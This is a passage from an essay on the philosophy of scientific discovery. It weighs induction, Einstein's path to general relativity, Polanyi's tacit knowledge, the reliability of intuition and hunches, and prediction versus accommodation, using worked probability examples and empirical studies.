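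McLaughlin also criticises Simon, who said that his account of invention did not involve induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. On Simon's view, a program that finds a pattern in a table is only describing the table, so he does not have to answer David Hume's question of what justifies induction.

But many patterns fit the same table. The figures for the three planets fit Kepler's law, *P* = *D*^1.5, and they also fit

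*P* = *D*^1.5 + (*D* − 1)(*D* − 4)(*D* − 9),

because the added part is zero at distances of 1, 4 and 9. At a distance of 16, Kepler's law gives a period of 64 and the other formula gives 1,324. As a description of the table, the longer formula is just as accurate. BACON's rule is to propose that a nearly constant quantity *always* has that value, which is worth doing only if simple patterns tend to continue.

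Simon could say that BACON merely proposes the formula and that any support for it comes from later tests. McLaughlin objects that, without an inductive assumption, Kepler's law would deserve no more attention than the longer formula, and Simon would have no answer to Laudan's charge that studying invention has no bearing on knowledge.

### The evidence needed to single out a hypothesis

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argues more generally, in *Einstein's Arrogance*, that finding the right hypothesis among a great many already takes a lot of evidence, whether the person reasons it out or has a hunch.

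He measures evidence in *bits*, each of which doubles the odds in favour of a hypothesis. Suppose exactly one of 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) equally likely hypotheses is true. The odds against any particular one are about 1.07 billion to 1. Thirty bits of evidence for it bring the odds to about even. Ten more bits multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, to about 1,024 to 1 in its favour, a probability of about 99.9%.

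To see why, suppose there are about a billion candidates, the true one passes every test, and each false one has a 50% chance of passing each time. After 30 tests, an average of one false candidate remains alongside the true one. After 40, the average is about 0.001. The first 30 tests, three-quarters of the evidence, were therefore needed just to make a single hypothesis as likely as not. In Yudkowsky's own example there are 100 million candidates, so a test that only one false candidate in a million would pass still leaves about a hundred false ones.

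Yudkowsky uses this to defend a remark attributed to Albert Einstein. In 1919 Arthur Eddington led expeditions to observe a solar eclipse and test whether the sun's gravity bends starlight as general relativity predicts. Asked what he would do if the observations did not match the prediction, Einstein supposedly said he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct.

Yudkowsky argues that this was less arrogant than it sounds. The theory was right, so Einstein must have had enough evidence to single it out when he first wrote it down. It would be a strange coincidence if he had barely enough. If finding the theory took 29.3 bits of evidence and he had 29.5, the odds in its favour would have been only about 1.15 to 1. People also use evidence inefficiently, so he probably had far more than the minimum.

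Yudkowsky (2008) says in *Einstein's Speed* that most of this evidence came from other laws of physics. Einstein learned what physical laws are generally like and used that to predict the next one. The new theory had to agree with special relativity, for example, and conserve energy and momentum. As far as Yudkowsky knew, Einstein used Mercury's orbit only as a check at the end.

### Luck and famous successes

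In a comment on the first essay, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that most theorists who believe they have the right theory are wrong, and that Einstein might have been "a lucky draw from the same process".

Luck can make up for missing bits of evidence, though each missing bit halves the chance of success. Suppose Einstein had 23 of the 30 bits he needed. About 128 candidates would remain, so a random choice would have a 1 in 128 chance of being right. If 100 theorists with the same evidence each chose independently, there would be a 54% chance that at least one of them was right. Historians would then write about that theorist, who might have had no better grounds than the others.

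Yudkowsky warns that history mostly remembers whoever reached the truth first. But he argues that chance alone can't explain Einstein's success, because there are too many possible theories and Einstein succeeded several times in a row. This argument rules out guessing without evidence, but not a mixture of good evidence and some luck. To estimate fairly how much was luck, we would also have to count Einstein's failures and other theorists who reasoned the same way.

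One of those failures occurred while Einstein was developing general relativity. Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Arch and scaffold*, describe how in 1912–13 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann considered equations close to the final ones but gave them up. In June 1913 they published different ones, known as the *Entwurf* ("draft") equations. By late 1914 Einstein thought he could show that the conservation of energy and momentum, together with his other requirements, allowed only the *Entwurf* equations. In October 1915 he discovered that this argument was invalid. In November he returned to the equations he had given up and then corrected them twice in three weeks.

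Einstein had also calculated Mercury's orbit much earlier than Yudkowsky thought. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun gradually moves around the sun, and Newton's theory left 45 arcseconds of this movement per century unexplained, give or take 5. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) reports that Einstein and his friend Michele Besso worked out in 1913 what the *Entwurf* theory implied. Their first answer was 1,821 arcseconds, because they had used a solar mass ten times too large and the formula squares the mass. The correct answer for that theory was 18. Einstein did not mention this in print and kept working on the theory for two more years. In November 1915 his new theory gave 43, and he listed the 18 among his reasons for abandoning the old one.

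Some of this history supports Yudkowsky. If there were a billion possible theories, four sets of equations would be very few to try, since four tries make up for only two missing bits. But nobody has counted the possible theories of gravity or shown that they were equally likely, so the figure of 30 bits is only an illustration.

The *Entwurf* theory is a more serious difficulty. Einstein reached it with much the same evidence and thought he could show that it was the only choice. Yudkowsky starts from the fact that general relativity is right and infers that Einstein had enough evidence to find it. Einstein could not have used that argument in 1914 to learn whether the *Entwurf* equations were right.

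### Which of Einstein's premises did the work?

Yudkowsky's account gives a large role to Einstein's conviction that nobody in a closed room could tell whether the room was accelerating or the rest of the universe was. In *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics*, Norton (2020) considers such principles an unreliable guide. For instance, Einstein hoped that a body's inertia would come entirely from the other masses in the universe, but this does not hold in general relativity, and he eventually dropped the idea.

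Norton argues that less famous requirements did much to lead Einstein to his theory. The theory had to conserve energy and momentum, agree with Newton's where Newton's had succeeded, and imply that all bodies fall equally fast. In 1912 Einstein found that his theory of gravity at the time violated the conservation of momentum, and he changed its equation even though this compromised one of his favourite principles. He then turned the conservation requirement into a procedure for finding equations, which physicists still use as the quickest way to derive the equations of 1915. Norton's earlier paper, *Eliminative Induction as a Method of Discovery* (1995), treats Einstein's work as a case of ruling out possibilities until one is left.

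This is close to generative justification, and it has the same weakness as Newton's derivation. The conservation procedure also produced the *Entwurf* equations, because Einstein combined it with a bad premise. By analogy with electricity, he had represented the gravitational field as a single rate of change in the quantities that describe the geometry of space and time. In 1915 he replaced this with a sum of three such rates of change and called his earlier choice "a fateful prejudice". The *Entwurf* equations were wrong because they depended on this poorly supported analogy as well as on the well-supported conservation laws.

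### The consequentialist's reply

A consequentialist can accept that derivations and plausibility arguments matter, but count them as prior support. They make a hypothesis more probable before a test, and so affect what a successful test shows, but the test still has to confirm the hypothesis. In Yudkowsky's terms, 25 bits of evidence from what scientists already know and 15 from new, independent tests have the same effect as 40 bits from tests alone.

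This reply abandons the Central Dogma as Nickles states it. Newton's laws of motion are not consequences of the inverse-square law, but they help support it. A consequentialist can still make the weaker claim that all support comes from testing something, since experiments tested the laws of motion and astronomers' observations tested Kepler's law. Nickles could accept much of this, because he never denied that testing matters. He argues that a derivation can transfer support from claims scientists have already tested to one they haven't.

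New tests are still necessary because a derivation can go wrong without anyone noticing, as Einstein's did for about a year. The philosopher Mario Alai gives a related reason in a paper in *Justification, Creativity, and Discoverability in Science* (Magnani, 2024). Theorists build hypotheses to fit the facts they know, so even false hypotheses will fit those facts, but a false hypothesis can correctly predict an unlikely new fact only by chance. Theorists can also choose premises because they lead to a conclusion they already favour, and testing a new prediction helps to expose this.

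Einstein came to put little weight on tests. In 1952 he wrote to the physicist Max Born that his equations would be convincing even without the bending of light, the movement of Mercury's orbit or the effect of gravity on the colour of light. He thought so because they do without inertial frames, the privileged standards of unaccelerated motion that influence everything else without being influenced in return. Norton replies that no deeper principle forbids such frames and that only experience can show whether they exist. In 1914 Einstein had also believed, mistakenly, that the *Entwurf* theory made all motion relative. That theory accounted for only 18 of Mercury's 45 missing arcseconds.

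## The view that inquiry rests on tacit judgement, and the record of hunches

A derivation can support a hypothesis only if someone can state the premises. But scientists often can't say why an idea seems promising, or why they chose one problem over another. They rely on *tacit judgement*, which is skilled judgement, such as a hunch, whose grounds the person can't fully state. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, argued that no inquiry could start or continue without it. If he was right, a hypothesis can have good grounds that its author can't write down. Other people may then have to judge those grounds by how often the author's hunches succeed.

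### Meno's paradox

Plato's *Meno* contains an argument that nobody can inquire into anything. In Socrates' version, which Buzzoni quotes in *Serendipity between psychology and logic of scientific discovery*, people cannot search for what they know, because they already have it, or for what they don't know, because they would not know what to look for. Plato's answer was that the soul learned everything before birth, so discovery is really remembering. Buzzoni objects that this only moves the problem back, since the soul must at some time have learned things it did not know.

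Polanyi draws a different conclusion in *The Tacit Dimension*, in a passage reproduced on the web page *more Meno*. He accepts that the argument would be sound if people could state everything they know. But people do look for solutions and find them, so he argues that they must know things they cannot tell.

Polanyi thought that a scientist who sees a good problem already has a partly unspoken grasp of something hidden. Certain facts seem to the scientist to belong together, though nobody yet understands how. The problem is good if that impression is true, and original if nobody else has it. In *Problem Solving* (1957), Polanyi therefore counts seeing a problem as a discovery in its own right, and one that can be mistaken. For example, when General Baeyer treated the disagreement over gravity in Berlin as a problem, he assumed it had a cause someone could find, but it might have come from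 many small errors that nobody would ever trace.

*Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* (1974) replies that the paradox is easy to escape without tacit knowledge. One way is to distinguish knowing the answer from knowing what would count as an answer. In the *Meno*, for example, Socrates draws a square with sides of 2 feet and asks an enslaved boy for a square with twice the area, or 8 square feet. The boy suggests sides of 4 feet, which gives 16, then 3 feet, which gives 9. With Socrates' help, he finds that the square built on the diagonal of the first one has an area of 8. He and Socrates could state exactly what they were looking for from the start, and reject the wrong answers, without any unspoken knowledge of the right one.

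This answers the paradox as Plato posed it, but a clear description of the goal doesn't tell anyone where to look. The boy needed Socrates to draw the diagonal. Polanyi makes the stronger claim that a kind of foreknowledge steers people's guesses in the right direction. Without it, he thought, their chance of success would be zero. He cites Alan Turing's calculation that a common sliding-square puzzle has 20,922,789,888,000 arrangements. Someone inspecting one a minute would need about 40 million years to see them all (Polanyi's figure of 4 million is a slip). People solve such puzzles in an afternoon, but they can do so by an easily stated method, such as putting one row in order at a time, so the size of the search does not show that tacit knowledge guides them.

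Polanyi also held that people solving a mathematical problem need a reliable sense of getting closer to the answer. The psychologist Janet Metcalfe studied that sense by asking people, at regular intervals, how close they felt to a solution. Wiley and Miller (2026) report in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments* that people could tell when they were nearing the answer to a routine mathematics problem, but not when they were about to solve a puzzle that required a new way of seeing the problem. Those puzzles most resemble the leaps that Polanyi wanted to explain, so his account does badly on the cases most important to him.

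Some of his other claims are matters of definition. He denied that anyone can make a discovery by following definite rules, because another person could retrace and repeat the steps. By that definition, BACON discovered nothing, even though its formula for the planets is as accurate as Kepler's.

### Why rules need unstated skill

Polanyi's case is stronger when he turns from finding problems to following rules. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he argues that explicit knowledge is useless until someone tacitly understands and applies it. To correct a lean on a bicycle, for instance, the rider should steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of the lean. Cyclists do this without having heard of the rule, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off. A manual could add instructions for using the rule, but the reader would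 have to apply those too, and would eventually have to act without further instructions.

Polanyi also cites a 1949 experiment by the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not say which syllables they were. They had learned a regularity they could not state, though the experimenters could state it because they had chosen the syllables. Someone else may therefore be able to put into words what a person knows but can't express.

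That distinction also matters for a well-known laboratory example. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) followed physicists who were measuring how long a sapphire crystal rings after it is set vibrating. The more slowly the ringing dies away, the higher the crystal's quality factor, or Q. Designers of gravitational-wave detectors wanted high-Q mirrors because they produce less noise. For about 20 years a group at Moscow State University had reported Q values for sapphire of up to 400 million, but until the summer of 1999 nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million.

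In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q reading. The Russian physicist came back the next summer, and after another week's work the group measured a Q of more than 100 million.

The difficulty was hanging the crystal. It sits in a loop of thread, and any friction between them drains energy from the vibration and lowers the reading. The Glasgow group had used steel piano wire, while the Russian visitor used fine silk, which he greased by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. This worked for some of the Glasgow physicists but not for others, whose skin was too dry. A book by the Moscow group had mentioned the need for fat but gave no amount, and the physicists judged by eye whether the crystal had enough. They also learned patience. They would once have accepted a low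 value after getting it several times in a morning, but their visitor would keep making tiny adjustments for days.

Before the physicists could treat a repeated low reading as evidence that sapphire has a low Q, they had to judge whether they had hung the crystal well enough, and the hypothetico-deductive pattern gave them no rule for that. Tacit judgement therefore affects the testing of hypotheses as well as their invention. The physicists could, however, state one reason for preferring the high readings. A badly hung crystal can lose energy in many ways, but hardly anything can accidentally add energy at exactly the right frequency.

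Collins counts knowledge as tacit if people can't put it into words or simply haven't done so. Nobody had yet written down much of what the Glasgow group learned, and Collins described a good deal of it. He also mentions that an Australian group reported independently repeating the Russian result in July 1999. The existing written instructions were not enough for Glasgow, but better ones might have worked.

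### Learning from worked examples

Thomas Kuhn's account of how students learn physics gives Polanyi's view some support. In a postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn noted that students often say they have understood a chapter perfectly but can't solve the problems at the end of it. They know Newton's second law, but each kind of problem needs it in a different form. The force on a falling stone is its whole weight, while the force that moves a pendulum along its arc is only the part of the weight that acts in that direction. Students learn which form to use by working through solved problems until they can see how a new one resembles one they know. Polanyi had said much the same about mathematics, adding that even the maxims for solving problems have to be learned by practice.

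Kuhn called these solved problems *exemplars*, and thought research scientists use them too. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and came to see a pendulum's swing as similar. Christiaan Huygens analysed a solid swinging body by imagining it as many of Galileo's simple pendulums joined together. Daniel Bernoulli later saw that water flowing out of a hole in a tank resembled Huygens's pendulum, and used the resemblance to work out the speed of the flow.

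In each case, a resemblance to a solved problem supplied a hypothesis. This account of where ideas come from is more definite than Whewell's "happy thought" or Peirce's instinct for guessing, because it identifies what the scientist has to learn. It also explains how training can mislead, as Le Verrier's success with Uranus misled him about Mercury.

Kuhn's examples are weaker evidence that such resemblances must remain unspoken. Huygens and Bernoulli published theirs, so other people could check the reasoning. Scientists may need practice to notice a resemblance without needing it to assess the resemblance afterwards.

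### Criticising a judgement that has no stated grounds

A critic can examine a stated argument one premise at a time, as Duhem did with Newton's derivation of gravity, but a hunch has no stated premises to examine. It may come from thirty years of experience or from prejudice, and neither the critic nor the person who has the hunch can tell which.

Polanyi raised this worry himself, asking whether he was giving up the explicit reasoning that protects critical thought. He answered that explicit reasoning doesn't work for some tasks. People who put on spectacles that swap left and right go about helplessly for days, though they know exactly what correction to make. Eventually they learn to see properly without knowing how they do it. The example shows that people need tacit skills, but it gives no reason to trust any particular hunch. Anyone can see immediately whether the wearer has adapted,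 but not whether a hunch about the structure of a molecule is right.

A better reply is that other people can check a judgement's results without knowing its grounds. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect dangerous infections in babies before the blood tests came back positive, but couldn't at first explain how. Doctors could still compare each warning with the later test. Researchers then interviewed the nurses about particular cases and identified the signs they were using. Some of these were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the signs with nurses at another hospital and used them to train new staff. The nurses' good record gave the researchers a reason to look for the grounds of their judgements, and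 once the researchers had found them, others could criticise and improve them.

A record of correct hunches can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a feeling that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and was usually right. He checked his intuition by feeling patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he was giving them the disease. Someone who counted only his correct predictions would have thought him a gifted diagnostician.

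### When intuition becomes reliable

Like Einstein's success, Kekulé's dream is poor evidence of how often hunches succeed, because nobody collected the dreams of chemists whose structures turned out wrong. Kahneman and Klein make a similar complaint about books that celebrate business leaders for trusting their gut feelings. They write that many of these leaders' successes owe more to luck than to genius.

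The two psychologists started from opposite sides. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other experts whose intuition went right. After several years of discussion they agreed on two conditions for reliable intuition:

- The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, even if nobody can say what they are.
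- The person must have had enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Chess meets both conditions. By one estimate, a master recognises between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns and needs about ten years of serious play to learn them. Long-term political forecasting does not meet both conditions, and in a roughly 15-year study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, highly educated experts predicted political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

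People can't tell by introspection whether they meet the conditions. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he still felt that he understood each new candidate.

Even skilled people may overrate their own judgement. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Other people had independently diagnosed the 861 patients. For each clinician, Goldberg worked out a formula that imitated the clinician's judgements by weighting each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, probably because a formula applies the same weights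 every time, while people judge the same case differently on different days.

Psychologists call this the "bootstrapping effect", using the word in another sense. It counts against the idea that tacit judgement always contains something that no rule can capture. In Goldberg's study, a formula with 11 weights captured the useful part of each clinician's judgement. In a wider review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, formulas did better than people in 63, about equally well in 65, and worse in 8.

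These studies involved many similar cases and a question that someone had already chosen. Kahneman and Klein point out that a formula needs a reliable list of variables, a measurable outcome and a body of comparable cases. A scientist looking for a new hypothesis often has none of these. But without comparable cases, the scientist also has little chance to develop a reliable intuition. Einstein had only a few sets of gravitational equations to learn from, and in 1914 he felt sure of a set that was wrong.

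Kahneman and Klein also found that experts are usually skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. A physicist who can tell at a glance that an instrument is faulty may be no better than others at judging which new theory is worth five years of work. Whether scientists have good hunches therefore depends on the task and on how quickly they learn whether they were right.

### Chemists' habits and randomly chosen reactions

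It seems that chemists could develop good intuition for making crystals, because a reaction may take only a day and they can then see whether any crystals have formed. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, tested whether chemists' favourite ingredients for one family of crystals work better than others.

The crystals are metal oxides that form around amines, a large class of nitrogen compounds. In a database of published structures, the most popular 17% of the amines appeared in 79% of the crystals. Chemists might have preferred those amines because they are more likely to produce crystals, or because other chemists had already used them.

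Jia and colleagues chose 55 amines that were easy to buy and similar in price. Of these, 27 were popular, 16 were unpopular, and 12 did not appear in the database. The researchers planned ten reactions for each amine and reported 548. They chose the acidity and the amount of amine at random within set limits. The students who carried out the reactions and scored the results did not know which amines were popular. A reaction counted as a success if it produced single crystals large enough for the usual X-ray analysis.

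| | Amines tested | At least one success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 27 | 17 | 63% |
| Unpopular or absent | 28 | 21 | 75% |

The popular amines did slightly worse, but chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in that direction about a quarter of the time. So the results provide no evidence that popular amines are more likely to make crystals.

The laboratory's notebooks suggest how such habits survive. Over three years, three students had run 557 similar reactions, almost all at a pH of 8, the value in the first published report. The random reactions showed that crystals can form over a wide range of pH, although higher values worked more often. Chemists get quick feedback only on the reactions they try, so someone who always works at pH 8 never learns what happens at pH 5. This is a weakness in applying Kahneman and Klein's conditions to research, because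 a person can have plenty of practice and prompt results and still learn nothing about the options they habitually avoid.

Jia and colleagues also trained two computer models to predict which reactions would succeed, one on 467 reactions that people had chosen and the other on 370 random ones. On 110 new reactions, the first model was right 69% of the time and the second 79%. Since 69 of the new reactions failed, predicting failure every time would have been right 63% of the time, only a little less often than the first model. But the researchers had also chosen the conditions of the new reactions at random, which favoured the model trained on random reactions.

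A further experiment gave results more favourable to the chemists. The researchers ran reactions that one model predicted would succeed and the other predicted would fail. For the two amines where both models made such predictions, 16 of 20 reactions succeeded for the model trained on people's choices and 12 of 20 for the model trained on random reactions. For six other amines, only the model trained on random reactions made any such predictions, and at least one succeeded for every amine. People's choices seem to have been good data about a narrow range of chemistry.

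The study's random values clustered around those in the published literature, and their limits came from what chemists already knew about acidity and solubility, so the study did not compare chemists with blind chance. The researchers also did not ask any chemist to predict the result of a particular reaction. The study shows that a community's habits can persist without being the best choices, but it does not show that an individual chemist's hunches are worthless. Popular choices are sometimes good ones. Jia and colleagues mention that 36% of entries in a database of protein structures report using additives called polyethylene glycols to form the crystals. The true success rate of these additives is 59%, so researchers may be underusing them.

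### Solutions that arrive with an "aha"

Polanyi wrote that a discovery always comes with a conviction that it is true, but he said the same of a "supposed discovery". A feeling that accompanies every idea, right or wrong, would not help a researcher choose between them. Psychologists have tested whether the feeling of sudden insight is any more informative.

A typical puzzle gives three words, such as "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", and asks for a fourth that goes with all of them. (The answer is "cheese".) After each answer, people report whether it came to them suddenly or whether they worked it out in steps. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports the results for about 430 people on this puzzle and two others:

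| Puzzle | Correct when the answer came by insight | Correct when it came by analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Three-word puzzle | 63% | 38% |
| TriBond | 38% | 19% |
| LocBond | 63% | 34% |

On all three, answers that came by insight were much more likely to be right. According to *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles*, Carola Salvi and colleagues had found the same pattern with anagrams, incomplete drawings and rebus puzzles, in which an arrangement of words or pictures stands for a phrase.

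Part of the difference may come from which answers people give. Salvi and colleagues suggest that an insight arrives complete or not at all, so someone without one runs out of time and gives no answer, while someone working in steps can guess when time is short. Suppose two people each try ten puzzles and solve four. One waits for insights and gives one wrong answer, so four of five answers are right, or 80%. The other works in steps and guesses wrongly on the remaining six, so four of ten are right, or 40%. The feeling of insight would still help someone decide whether to trust an answer, but the higher accuracy would not show that waiting for insights solves more problems.

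The feeling may also be a reaction to having found the answer. Wiley and Miller gave 377 students four puzzles that involved moving matches or coins, and asked them to rate how much each solution felt like an "aha" moment. The feeling was strongest when students' first move was right. If it came from seeing a problem in a new way, it should have been strongest when they began with a wrong approach and then corrected it. On this evidence, the feeling is more closely tied to reaching a correct solution than to any special way of thinking.

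An "aha" experience does not guarantee that a solution is correct, even on puzzles. *What about False Insights?* found that people also have these experiences with wrong solutions, though weaker ones on average. Wiley and Miller cite experiments in which researchers made people report more "aha" experiences by adding irrelevant things that suddenly improved their mood or made their thinking feel easier.

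The puzzle answers are also easier to check than most hypotheses. Someone who thinks of "cheese" can check it against the three words in a second. *The Aha! Glow* distinguishes such tasks, which have a single correct answer, from open-ended ones in which people produce many ideas of varying merit. When there is a single correct answer, people may be comparing their idea with something they already know. Kekulé had no answer to compare his ring with until chemists had counted the compounds. People also tend to overestimate how much insight contributes to creative work compared with steady effort, which may be one reason the dream is the best-known part of his story.

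### Forecasting whether findings will replicate

The puzzles have little to do with scientists' professional knowledge. In other studies, researchers forecast whether published findings would replicate, meaning whether a new study using the same method would get a similar result. Some of these studies used prediction markets, in which researchers trade a contract that pays, say, one dollar if the replication succeeds and nothing if it fails. A price of 70 cents means that the traders as a group consider success about 70% likely.

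In 2021 Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled four such projects from the social and behavioural sciences, covering 103 findings. The markets predicted the outcome correctly 73% of the time. About half of the findings replicated, so always giving the same answer would have been right about half the time. Simple surveys were nearly as informative as the markets. Average survey answers had a correlation of 0.56 with the outcomes, compared with 0.58 for market prices, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

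Researchers therefore know something about which findings to trust, but some of that knowledge may not be tacit. Gordon and colleagues also found that replication was related to the original study's p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as strong if there were no real effect. A forecaster who distrusted findings with high p-values would be following a rule that anyone could write down.

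In a later study, published in 2024, Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues had participants judge 100 claims from research in the early months of the Covid-19 pandemic that had not yet been peer reviewed. Participants discussed the claims in groups and revised their estimates, and the researchers then carried out 29 new replications. Participants with more experience of such work classified 61% of the claims correctly, compared with 69% for beginners. Experience gave no visible advantage, though the difference is too small, on so few claims, to be evidence that beginners are better. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest a reason. A researcher may read thousands of papers but seldom learn which would replicate, because most findings are never retested and the rest may wait years.

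Forecasting also differs from thinking of a hypothesis. In all these studies, the participants judged claims that other people had already stated. Someone good at that could help a laboratory decide which of ten hypotheses to test first but be unable to suggest an eleventh. Conversely, a scientist whose ideas usually fail would make a poor forecaster, but might be the only person to think of the one that succeeds.

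## What a successful test leaves uncertified

If tests alone can establish a hypothesis, passing enough of them should make up for a poor source, and whether the hypothesis came from a derivation or a hunch would matter only until the results came in. The views described so far first disagree over whether tests alone are enough, and simple arithmetic answers part of that question.

### What one positive result is worth

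Suppose a test gives a positive result for 80% of true hypotheses (its *power*) and 5% of false ones (its false-positive rate). Two laboratories each use it on 1,000 hypotheses.

The first laboratory has a hit rate of 10%, so 100 of its 1,000 hypotheses are true. It gets 80 positive results from the true hypotheses and 45 from the 900 false ones. A hypothesis that passes therefore has an 80 in 125 chance of being true, or 64%. The second laboratory has a hit rate of 1%. It gets 8 positive results from its 10 true hypotheses and about 50 from its 990 false ones, so a hypothesis that passes has only a 14% chance of being true.

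Each positive result multiplies the odds in favour of a hypothesis by 80/5, or 16. Further independent tests give these probabilities:

| Positive results in a row | Hit rate of 10% | Hit rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 64% | 14% |
| 2 | 97% | 72% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 98% |

The source of a hypothesis makes a large difference to its credibility after it passes one test, and almost none after it passes three. Laudan's claim that a good source only saves time is therefore nearly right where tests are cheap and easy to repeat. It is wrong for a hypothesis that will get only one test, perhaps because the test needs a rare eclipse or a ten-year medical trial.

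The figures in the table are correct only if whatever caused one false positive won't cause the next. If a contaminated chemical produced the first result and the laboratory uses the same bottle again, a second positive result leaves the probability at 14%. The physician kept predicting typhoid correctly because he was spreading it with his unwashed hands.

The table's figures also depend on a false hypothesis having only a 5% chance of passing. The chance may be higher if someone built the hypothesis to fit the result.

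### Fitting known facts and predicting new ones

Philosophers say that a hypothesis *accommodates* data if someone built it to fit them, and *predicts* data if it fits them without having been built to. Augustin Fresnel's wave model of diffraction, the spreading of light around the edges of objects, is a famous case of both. He entered it for a French Academy of Sciences prize in 1818. The model gave the known pattern of light and dark bands for straight edges. Siméon Poisson, a judge who favoured the rival particle theory, worked out that it also implied a bright spot at the centre of a round disk's shadow. Nobody involved seems to have expected the spot, but it appeared when François Arago did the experiment.

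Giere argues in *Testing Theoretical Hypotheses* that the spot was a good test of the model and the straight edges were not. Fresnel would not have put forward a model that got the straight edges wrong, so any model he submitted was almost certain to pass that test, whether it was true or false. In the table's terms, the false-positive rate was close to 100%, so passing multiplied the odds that the model was true by about 1.

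Giere doesn't think the result has to be new. If someone had seen the spot a century earlier and Fresnel had never heard of it, the spot would have tested his model just as well. But if Fresnel had known about the spot, designed his model to produce it and kept quiet, he would have deceived the judges about how good the test was.

Data can sometimes support a hypothesis built to fit them, so Giere's argument is too strong if it rules this out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives a counterexample from the philosopher Colin Howson. Someone draws a ticket from an urn 1,000 times, replacing it each time, and 620 of the draws are black. The draws strongly support the hypothesis that about 62% of the tickets in the urn are black, even though they also suggested it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo makes a similar point about calculating a class's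 average test score. The calculated average would fit the scores whatever they were, but it could hardly be false.

In the urn example, there is already good reason to think that the draws are random and that only one number is unknown. The philosopher John Worrall bases a general account on this. He divides a theory into a core claim and the numbers it leaves open, called *free parameters*. The wave theory of light, for example, does not specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp, but physicists can calculate it from the bands that appear when the light passes through two slits. Those bands support the claim that sodium light is a wave of that length only if there is independent support for the claim that light is a wave. But once the wavelength is fixed, the theory implies a definite pattern for a single slit, and checking for that pattern does test the theory. Similarly,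 some readings in BACON.4's table of currents fixed the parameters, and the others tested Ohm's law.

Worrall calls evidence *use-novel* when nobody used it to build the theory. Schindler points out in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness* that Worrall has two incompatible versions of this idea. One depends on whether the scientist actually used the evidence, and the other depends only on whether the theory has a free parameter that the evidence could fix.

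The *Entwurf* theory's failure to explain Mercury's orbit may have influenced Einstein's choice of a new theory, but general relativity had no free parameter that he could have set to get 43 arcseconds per century. The orbit therefore counts fully in general relativity's favour on the second version and perhaps not on the first. The second version is easier to apply, because anyone can look for free parameters without knowing what a scientist was thinking. Its weakness is that a scientist may still have tried fifty other theories on the same data before choosing one without free parameters.

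### Overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober propose in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004) that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which means fitting the errors in the data as well as the pattern.

Suppose a quantity *y* is always exactly twice *x*, but the measurements are slightly off. At *x* = 1, 2, 3 and 4, a scientist measures 2.1, 3.8, 6.3 and 7.8. The best straight line misses these points by up to about 0.3. A cubic curve, which has four adjustable numbers instead of two, can pass through all four points exactly. At *x* = 5, where the true value is 10, the line predicts 9.9 and the cubic predicts 6.5. The cubic fits the known data better but predicts worse because it also fits the measurement errors.

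Hitchcock and Sober use a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike to say when a closer fit is worth having. The estimated predictive accuracy of a family of curves is

log P(data | best-fitting curve) − *k*,

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. With natural logarithms, each extra parameter has to make the data at least 2.7 times as probable to be worth adding. The cubic has two more than the line, so it would have to make the data about 7.4 times as probable. If the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, it makes them only about 2.6 times as probable, so the line gets the better score.

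Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists. Penny proposes a theory after seeing part of the data and successfully predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before proposing hers. If an observer can calculate a score for both theories, it doesn't matter who predicted what. But if the observer doesn't know what the theories are or how the scientists built them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and the observer has no similar evidence about Annie. Hitchcock and Sober take no position on how often real science is like this. Most theories outside statistics have no clear list of parameters, and for them a successful prediction may be the best check available.

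A model can fit noisy data perfectly, errors included, and still predict new data well. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses this as "benign" overfitting. The straight line and the cubic illustrate the risk that a close fit will predict badly, and new data can show whether it does.

### Evidence about the predictor

A successful prediction can also be evidence about the process that produced the hypothesis. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and says the next toss will be heads. Another correctly predicts all 99 tosses and also says the next will be heads. Most people would trust the second person more, although both assert the same sequence.

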